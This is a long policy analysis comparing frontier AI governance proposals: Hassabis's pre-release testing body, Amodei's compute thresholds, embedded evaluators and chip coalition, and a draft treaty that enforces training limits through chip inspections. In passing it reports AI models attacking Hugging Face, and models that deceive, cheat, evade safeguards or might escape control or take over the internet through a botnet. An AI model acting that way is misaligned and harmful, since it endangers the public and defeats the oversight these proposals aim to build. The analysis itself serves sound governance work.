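Frontier Labs would initially share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on tests relevant to national security. Assessors would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. They would also check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and reasoning that humans can read. Hassabis encouraged the labs to publish technical details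 of their models, vet key staff, protect their computers and fund enough safety research.

Hassabis suggested updating the tests every quarter at first. A benchmark becomes useless once every leading model scores near the top, and a developer can tune a model to do well on questions it has seen. The labs would help write the first tests, but he wanted the body to build enough expertise to write its own and keep them secret from the labs. Outside auditors could help.

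Testing would be voluntary until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body would also work with labs on serious vulnerabilities found after release.

At this point the plan looks more like the FAA's approval of new aircraft than like FINRA. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Gary Marcus welcomed the essay because in 2023 he had asked the Senate for testing before release, with drug approval as a possible model.

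The compulsory stage of Hassabis's proposal has all four parts of an enforcement mechanism, at least in outline. Developers must reach a pass mark, the tests measure whether they have, the standards body checks, and a lab that fails loses access to the US market. Of OpenAI's proposals, only the licences that Altman described to the Senate in 2023 came as close to a full enforcement mechanism. Hassabis did not set the pass mark or say who would keep a failed model off the market, though presumably the federal government would.

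Hassabis mentioned compute once in the framework, writing that the body's funding must be substantial, partly to provide "the necessary compute resources for large-scale testing". He was therefore referring to the body's own chips. He did not propose a FLOP threshold, chip tracking or data centre inspections.

### Why Hassabis wants an adaptable body

His main reason is that nobody knows what will happen next. Even the experts disagree, he argued, and a commercial and geopolitical race is pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it. A law that listed today's dangers might miss new ones that appear next year. He had made the same point in London in June 2025, when he asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change as the technology and its problems changed, as The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025) reports. A body with its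 own technical staff could replace a test within months. It would have to compete with the labs for those staff, so he wanted industry to fund it generously.

Hassabis gained another reason in June 2026, when the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of its next model to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call", according to Axios. With published tests and a fixed review period, a company would at least know what it had to do.

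These are good reasons to have a technical body that can revise its own rules, but weaker reasons to leave compute out, since that body could also revise a FLOP threshold every quarter. In the essay, Hassabis built his framework around testing and didn't argue against compute rules.

### What a test before release leaves out

The compulsory test would apply when a lab deployed a model in the American market. A lab could train a frontier model and use it only inside the company without ever having to pass the test. It could also sell a weaker version and keep the stronger one for its own research.

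An unreleased model can help build its successor, which can do the same without being released either. At Davos, Hassabis spoke of a "self-improvement loop that we're all working on" and said that such systems carried risks. In the essay, he listed control of recursively self-improving systems among the problems on the horizon. Unreleased models can also do harm directly, as OpenAI's did in July and September. The framework's good practices would offer some protection, since a lab's cybersecurity and staff vetting also cover its unreleased models, but Hassabis proposed only to encourage these practices.

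Records of compute could help fill this gap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that companies notify the government before a frontier training run and that auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres are used. In one version, the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The standards body would then know that there might be a model to test, though not whether that model was dangerous.

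The penalty of losing the US market would hurt Google, OpenAI and Anthropic badly, but it would matter much less to a developer that sells mainly in China or gives its models away. According to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body. Hassabis wants the rules to cover open models, and he told Axios that within 18 months such models could have grave biological and nuclear capabilities that no government could control. But once a developer has published a model for download, a failed test can at most stop law-abiding American companies from offering it, and people elsewhere will still have their copies.

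Denying chips would put pressure on a developer before it had trained the model. Ho and colleagues had written in 2023 that states could either refuse AI imports from countries without certification, much as they bar flights from places that fail international aviation standards, or make access to computing resources depend on taking part. Hassabis adopted something close to the first option and left out the second.

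Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the dangers became serious enough. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body funded by the labs could tell them to stop. FINRA depends on its members' fees and still expels some of them, so industry funding need not prevent enforcement, especially if most of the board is independent. But FINRA is backed by federal law and has detailed rules to apply. Hassabis did not say how much the labs would slow down, how anyone would measure it, or what would happen to a lab that did not slow down. Refusing to pass new models would delay their release, but the labs could keep training internally.

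The slowdown is also hard to reconcile with what he said at Davos in January, when he argued that a pause would be useless, even if the whole West joined, unless the rest of the world accepted minimum standards. In July he hoped that a body founded in the United States would lead other countries towards such standards, and he wanted it running by the end of the year. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun planning such a body. Until China takes part, any slowdown the body arranged would not meet the condition he gave Chang.

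## Amodei: mandatory testing at home and a coalition that shares chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed two separate uses for compute. In the United States, the amount of compute behind a company's models would help determine whether it must accept outside testing. Internationally, a coalition of democracies would share chips and chip-making equipment among its members and deny them to China and other adversaries, which would give countries an incentive to join.

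Neither use involves inspecting data centres. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees, to check what the companies do. In June 2026 he also asked for the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model, and by November he wanted it to be able to stop the training of one too.

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that the country should secure its AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers, and should test and audit powerful new models. In February 2025 he called the Paris AI summit a missed opportunity and again included chips among the things democracies had to govern. When ChinaTalk asked him that month how he reconciled export controls with his fear of an AI race, he said the two "aren't really opposed", because he worried about a race in which the United States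 and China were equally matched.

### Testing above 10^25 FLOP

Until 2026 Amodei argued mainly for disclosure. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers of AI were plausible but nobody knew what form they would take. A law written then, he argued, might have imposed pointless work while missing the most important risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company fixed a list of requirements for future models, he wrote, items that mattered very little could easily take up 95 per cent of the effort. A law is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

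For these reasons he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic instead supported disclosure laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He expected the evidence from disclosure to help legislators write more precise rules later.

Amodei decided that it was time for mandatory testing after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much damage frontier models could do in cybersecurity. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that models might act outside human control not long after. He now compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. Like Hassabis a month later, he proposed a system similar to the FAA's approval of aircraft.

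Anthropic published a legislative proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), with the essay on 10 June (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). It would cover developers that build "AI models requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP" and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The financial condition probably excludes more developers than the compute condition. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours of H100 time. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the run costs roughly $14 million, which many companies could afford. Far fewer spend $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer that passed 10^25 FLOP on a total budget of $200 million and gave its model away would be exempt from the rules, however dangerous the model was.

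Anthropic has moved towards a lower compute threshold. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Anthropic's 2026 figure is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that and the same as the European Union's.

Anthropic's framework uses compute as a proxy for capability. It is meant to cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, but it defines its scope by FLOP and money. Anthropic expects the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that legislators might then add a capability threshold. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

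The proposal would not require developers to report how much compute they used, or give anyone the specific job of checking it. Evaluators would also have to keep a model's cost and size confidential. This matters little for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which would clearly be covered, but more for a developer that is close to the threshold or unknown to the agency.

### What covered developers would have to do

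Developers would test whether their models could help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, escape human control, or automate research that made any of these dangers worse. They would publish a safety framework and certify every year that they had followed it. They would issue a risk report at least every six months and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Unlike Hassabis's compulsory test, the risk reports would cover models that a company uses only internally if these are substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

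Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, try the most capable models and question the company, then publish a review that includes any disagreements. Anthropic recognised that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

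Amodei's essay and the framework differ slightly on the power to stop a model. In the essay, he wrote that the government should be able to block or deter deployment when a model presents unacceptable risks. Anthropic agreed that there should ultimately be a way to do this, but called the subject difficult and offered policymakers a range of options. Under the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

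- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe from a model in use, even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further covered models until the developer had fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek to restrict access to an existing model. Anthropic listed possible protections against abuse of this power. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, and it might not be allowed to act on its own view of a model's risk.

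With those remedies, the proposal would have all four parts of an enforcement mechanism. It is the most detailed of the three leaders' plans, and it uses compute only to help decide who is covered. The least certain part is the limit, because "significant risk" is a judgement rather than a test score. If the agency could not judge the risk itself, it would have to rely on the developer or the evaluator, and a lenient evaluator could let a dangerous model through.

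Two days after Anthropic published its framework, the government used export-control law to bar the company from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. The Institute for Law & AI explains that this June order, which Hassabis described as a wake-up call, in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. The government could therefore already force a model's withdrawal, and Anthropic's proposal would give it a more orderly procedure for doing so.

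### When AI resembles nuclear material

Amodei doesn't expect the aviation model to last. He said the most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and threaten humanity as a whole. Governments may then need more aggressive measures than he proposed. He gave severe biological risks as an example, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the harm could be much greater than from a cyberattack.

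He did not describe the stronger measures, but the comparison suggests what they might involve. Aviation regulators approve a finished product, whereas the IAEA accounts for dangerous material. In Amodei's comparison the dangerous material is the AI system, so the equivalent would be to guard and account for the models themselves, which is hard because they are so easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to centrifuges, and under that comparison a regulator would instead account for the equipment that makes the material.

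Amodei thought it was too early to legislate for this stage, for the same reason he had opposed detailed rules in 2024. He wanted governments to deal with present dangers while preparing to respond faster later. But he also complained in the essay that Congress can take several years to act, and that even the steps policymakers were then considering were at least a year behind the technology. Some of that preparation takes years. For example, a government that wanted to know where all the advanced chips were would find it much easier to record each sale as it happened than to trace millions of chips afterwards.

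### Chips for members

The June essay also sets out a foreign policy. Amodei believes AI could become the main source of military and economic power. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He therefore wants democracies to lead and to form a coalition that the rest of the world has strong reasons to join.

Amodei wrote that members of the coalition would "freely share chips and semiconductor manufacturing equipment" and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would also coordinate their testing rules, defend one another against hostile uses of AI and spread its economic benefits. They would have to reject using AI for repression. Like-minded democracies would start the coalition, and other countries could join once they were ready to meet its standards. Ideally, he wrote, the entire world would eventually join.

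Anthropic has long seen chips as the best source of leverage over China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the United States. In a 2026 paper on competition with China, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient in frontier models and credited export controls with helping to protect the democracies' lead.

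Inspection requires a country to accept a limit and let inspectors check that it is keeping to it. The coalition could withhold chips without a country's consent or access to its data centres, by stopping chips and chipmaking machines from leaving the few firms that make them. It could therefore put pressure on a government that would never admit inspectors. But the coalition would not learn how that government used the chips it already had or could make at home. The pressure would also be the same whether a country outside the coalition trained its models carefully or recklessly, unless good conduct helped it to join.

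The coalition would need a way to detect violations before it could punish them by withholding chips. Amodei described "coordination among sovereign states" and did not give anyone the right to check whether members complied. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, but it requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards in return. The consortium proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would also have included checks on its members.

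This omission would matter most when a member broke the rules. If one country let a company release a model that had failed its safety tests, for example, the other members could only stop sending it new chips. If that country were the United States, whose companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, the others could do very little. The coalition could put much more pressure on China or a small member than on the United States, where the leading labs are.

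The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes the related criticism that if frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, its governance can't stop at the coalition's border. The institute wants the United Nations to begin work on verification, drawing on experience with arms control between rivals that do not trust each other.

### Keeping chips out of China

Amodei returned to chips in September, when he asked the US government to refuse China both powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, to pursue smugglers, and to curb remote use of data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Remote access is a gap in any policy that stops chips at the border, because a Chinese company can rent chips in another country and train a model on them without importing anything. To prevent this, someone must require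 data centre owners to check who their customers are.

Denial therefore requires some monitoring of chips inside friendly countries. In his June essay, Amodei supported two American export bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. By November, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he was asking for a third, the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, that bill would require advanced chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported. This comes close to chip tracking, and would help the government notice that a chip had reached a forbidden country, but it would not reveal what a permitted owner was doing with it.

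Amodei thinks these controls can "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" if companies and the government carry them out well. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes this passage. The paper interviewed Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, who called the argument contradictory because Amodei also accepts that slowing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation.

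As its headline suggests, the paper attributes his position to commercial interest. Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese rivals were short of chips. But Anthropic has also turned away customers over the same concern. According to Chhabra, in September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based in China and other restricted regions. A company interested only in sales would have had little reason to do this.

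### Evaluators inside the labs

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) concluded that testing was not enough and that capabilities had to grow more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of equally badly behaved AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

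Amodei saw little sense in a pause when campaigners called for one in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn how to align later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn far more from them. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided researchers used it for safety work. He called his approach "pacing", which meant taking the time to make models safe without halting training.

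His plan had three steps, though he did not insist on the order. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access like that of its employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the problem of verifying that those governments complied.

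Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. Amodei gave METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of a suitable evaluator. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

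Embedded evaluators could learn things that counting chips doesn't reveal. With a staff account, they might look up whether a cluster is training a new model or serving customers, and ask the engineers about it. But they can only work where a company lets them in, whereas satellites and sales records can help find a project whose owner wants to hide it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection holds for Anthropic's voluntary arrangement, in which the company chooses its evaluators and could presumably end their access. Amodei would make the arrangement compulsory. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and the White House Accord on Super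 Intelligence had recommended similar steps for the whole industry, but he still thought legislation was necessary.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei outlined that legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would rest on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block commercial releases, internal training and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block but expects many disputed decisions because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature.

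The power over internal training is an important addition because in June Amodei had asked only for a power to stop deployment, which would have left a company free to train a dangerous model and use it for its own research. Under his new plan, a government could step in before a model is finished. It would need to know about the training, which it would learn from the company's risk assessment or from the evaluators on site.

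The speed limit is a waiting period, a fixed time after training during which a new model may not be used to improve later ones. Amodei suggested "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", with an agency able to extend it substantially. He observed that companies have used AI in small ways for years, for instance to write code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds another, with no human involved or able to follow the process. He thought it would be dangerous for any company to allow this. The waiting period would let the ordinary uses continue while giving people time to examine each new model before companies use it in research.

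A lab could keep using its older models for research in the meantime. Under Amodei's wording, the lab could apparently also sell the new model or use it for safety work. The rule restricts what a particular model does, so a lab could obey it while running every chip it owned, and an inspector could not check compliance by counting chips. Evaluators would have to look at how the staff were using the model and separate safety research from work that makes models more capable, which is often difficult because the same experiment can do both.

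The waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which might encourage a lab to improve its models in steps too small to count as significant. When Lifland's group modelled the rule's effects, it assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement, and admitted that this assumption was generous. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants it to be longer. He also favours limiting the compute that companies use for AI research. Amodei disagrees, and puts more trust in blocking models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

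Amodei wanted the law to leave other penalties in place. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that companies that complied with the law should still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. A court could then award damages even if the regulator had approved the model.

When Amodei published the essay, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment, less than a quarter of the shortest period he proposed for the law. It also delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text, and it usually needs an enormous number of chips. Anthropic's other research continued, so the company postponed one large use of compute without reducing the total it could use.

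### A pause only with China

In Part 2, Amodei still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely. He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the two governments' agreement to set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

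On 6 December he qualified this in a post on X. He said neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He thought the chances of getting one were very low, and of keeping it for long even lower, but wrote that "we should try". This is largely consistent with his earlier statement, because his fear that an authoritarian state would get ahead would largely disappear if China paused as well. A pause would still mean losing some of AI's benefits, though a short one would limit the loss. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought a global pause could give researchers at least another year or two for safety work.

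He expected something less complete, in which democracies would regulate their own companies strictly. Meanwhile, export controls, better security at the labs and measures against distillation (training one model on another's answers) would slow China "enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". China might also slow down a little on its own, because AI threatens the Communist Party's political control. The two sides might agree on hotlines and on banning the most horrific military uses.

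In this scenario, chip controls extend the American lead, which gives American companies more time to work on safety before a Chinese competitor catches up. The strategy is coherent if the lead is long enough for that work, but Lifland doubts that it is. The strategy requires nothing of China that anyone would have to inspect. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, warns that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

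A verifiable pause would need much more. Evaluators work at Anthropic because the company invited them. China would have to offer similar access to its own labs or accept another check, such as data centre inspections.

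## The case for enforcing limits through chips

A verifiable pause that included China would require each country to let outsiders check what its data centres are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025, describes how these checks could work. Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

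The draft has all four parts of an enforcement mechanism, and each depends on compute. It states the main limit in FLOP. Inspectors measure compliance by monitoring chips and have a right to enter data centres. A country that breaks the rules can lose its hardware.

### Why limit chips instead of testing models

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A FLOP limit applies before the model exists, so it also covers models that a company never releases, which Hassabis's test would miss.

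Distrust between governments is another reason to enforce limits through chips. Neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other country's labs to report what their best models can do. Chips are harder to misrepresent than models because they occupy buildings and draw power, and someone has to make and sell them. An inspector who has counted the chips in a data centre knows the maximum amount of training its owner could have done there, even if the owner lies about everything else.

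Taking away chips is also the penalty for breaking the limits. It would stop even a secret government project in another country, which losing access to the American market would barely affect.

### How the draft agreement would work

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The coalition's technical body would first see the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and people could go on using them.

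Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s and house it in a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Every 90 days, countries would update a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move them into a larger monitored building and use them remotely. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

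The figure of 16 is based on how long a small cluster would take to exceed the training limit. Scher and colleagues assumed that an H100 working in low-precision arithmetic sustains about 10^15 FLOP per second, two and a half times the usual rate in a large training run. At that rate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The same arithmetic helps explain the schedule for finding existing clusters.

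| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | When authorities should have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The authorities would find each cluster of 10,000 chips or fewer at about the time a cluster of that size could first break the limit. Larger clusters could break it within hours, but intelligence agencies probably already know where those are. However, the schedule conflicts with the treaty's text, which allows only 120 days for a job that would take two years according to the appendix.

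Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. As in Amodei's coalition, members would get access to chips, but here they would have to accept inspectors in return.

Once the chips were in declared facilities, inspectors would check how they were being used. The inspectors would have continuous access at first, along with tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were running, and inspectors would rerun samples of that work. If inspectors could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

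For suspected secret sites, the draft borrows the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours after the coalition's council approved a visit, up to 20 times a year. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, require the country to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters first.

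The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would act only by consensus. China could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own territory, and either government could prevent a finding against itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and by letting any member act alone on credible evidence. The council could work much as written against a small country, but between the United States and China, the threat of sabotage or attack would ultimately enforce the agreement.

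### What the agreement would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would forgo useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse a system that concentrates AI hardware and tracks researchers, though they think letting a company build superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

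They would restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers do more with the same compute. The ban would cover general methods for making AI more capable, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no way to avoid them. Checking compliance would be harder than counting chips, since a few people with ordinary computers can develop an algorithm. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and auditors inside some organisations, and estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total.

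They also concede that their numbers are guesses and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the plan. They suggest starting with steps that both governments could take without limiting training, such as a joint declaration. The governments would then privately exchange information about the location and capacity of data centres and give advance notice of large training runs.

One of their assumptions is now out of date. In August 2025 they judged that using existing models, as opposed to training them, did not obviously seem capable of bringing superintelligence much closer. They warned that once models could automate much of AI research, inspectors would also need to control how people use them, which would be more intrusive. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI progress had sped up because models were helping to build their successors. A treaty drafted today would need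 rules for that kind of use, perhaps including caps on compute used for AI research.

### Accounting for 10,000 chips

Suppose a treaty allowed large training runs if operators declared them. An inspector visits a data centre with 10,000 H100s at the end of a 100-day period. Each chip can do about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so together they could have done 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP over the period. The operator declares one training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The inspector must check that this run took place as described and account for the remaining 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

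Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, but the inspector would need to repeat only a sample. The operator could save copies of the model during training, which would divide the run into, say, 10,000 stretches. The inspector would pick some at random, rerun each from its saved copy with the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. If 5 per cent of the stretches were false, enough to conceal 10^24 FLOP of other work, 90 random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. Those checks would repeat less than 1 per cent of the run, and a hundred H100s could finish them in under two months.

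The remaining 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP may have an innocent explanation. If power records show that the chips were idle for a tenth of the time, that accounts for 0.35 × 10^25. The operator might say it used the rest to answer customers' questions. A model performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that it processes. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP therefore corresponds to about 58 trillion tokens. The inspector can compare that figure with the company's billing records.

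Chips that answer questions spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so they look busy while doing less arithmetic than they could. An honest operator would therefore probably have handled far fewer questions than the chips' arithmetic capacity allows, and a shortfall doesn't prove cheating. The inspector needs a good estimate of how much work the chips actually did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes to get one from power meters and similar sensors, checking that the declared uses add up to the total. It also lists developing this method among the problems that researchers still have to solve.

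The lower the limit, the more exact the accounts must be. This operator's declared run is 20 times the draft agreement's ceiling, so it would already be illegal. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use less than 3 per cent of the data centre's capacity over the 100 days, so the inspector would have to account for more than 97 per cent of that capacity to rule one out. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to enforce, because the data centre would need about 290 days to reach it. For a 100-day period, the inspector would mainly need to count the chips and check that they were not contributing to a larger run elsewhere.

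Some of this bookkeeping might be avoidable. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does. The operator could put 4,300 of the chips, or 43 per cent, on slow connections, and inspectors could then check the cables instead of every task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that training across many small linked clusters could undermine any such exemption. The draft would ban research into this kind of training for that reason.

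### How much inspectors can verify today

A chip's location looks like the easiest thing to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a method that uses the secret key built into each advanced chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip uses its key to prove its identity in reply, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100s, and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is building its own.

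*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains that a quick reply shows a chip is near the server, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away. The method also can't find chips that are switched off, including those in warehouses and in transit. Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a first alarm and follow up with video or site visits. They also suggest asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Each of these checks could start within about a year, but they serve American export controls. China would be unlikely to trust a location check run by Nvidia or the US government, so a treaty would need servers and software that both sides had examined.

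Showing what the chips are doing is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out six ways to do it. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In principle each could confirm compliance alone, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. At present a cheat could probably get around the three technical methods, and much of the equipment does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues expect security features inside chips to take another two to five years.

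Until then, inspectors would have to work on site or insist on a shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these measures technically sufficient for declared facilities, because somebody can always cut the power to a building whose location is known. They did not assess whether governments and companies would accept them. A data centre that serves hospitals or banks would be very expensive to switch off every time the inspectors were unsure.

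The most serious problem is undeclared sites. Clusters of more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The draft agreement requires countries to find clusters as small as 16. It relies on each government to find those too small for satellites to detect, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers within its own borders. This could work well against companies, but it would not work against a government that was hiding its own project, which is the case that worries rivals most.

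The draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP therefore looks enforceable against companies in a country that wants to enforce it, but other countries could not verify it with much confidence. A limit of 10^26 would be easier to verify, since breaking it within 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, but a country might be able to hide even that many. Whistleblowers would matter a great deal, because a project of that size employs many people and the draft would offer asylum to any who reported it.

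Inspectors with this much access could also steal a model or learn military secrets. The draft would forbid them to remove data or storage devices, and at military and intelligence sites it would allow more automated checks and fewer visits. It may be better to repeat the sample computations on a small cluster that both sides have secured, so that inspectors can check the declared work without seeing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says such clusters still need to be built. It also warns that verification could centralise power, and suggests that any mechanism able to switch off chips should need approval from several parties.

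### What smuggling shows about chip tracking

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded them. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally, a range that shows how little people outside the trade know about it. Even 100,000 H100s, if gathered in one place, would be enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

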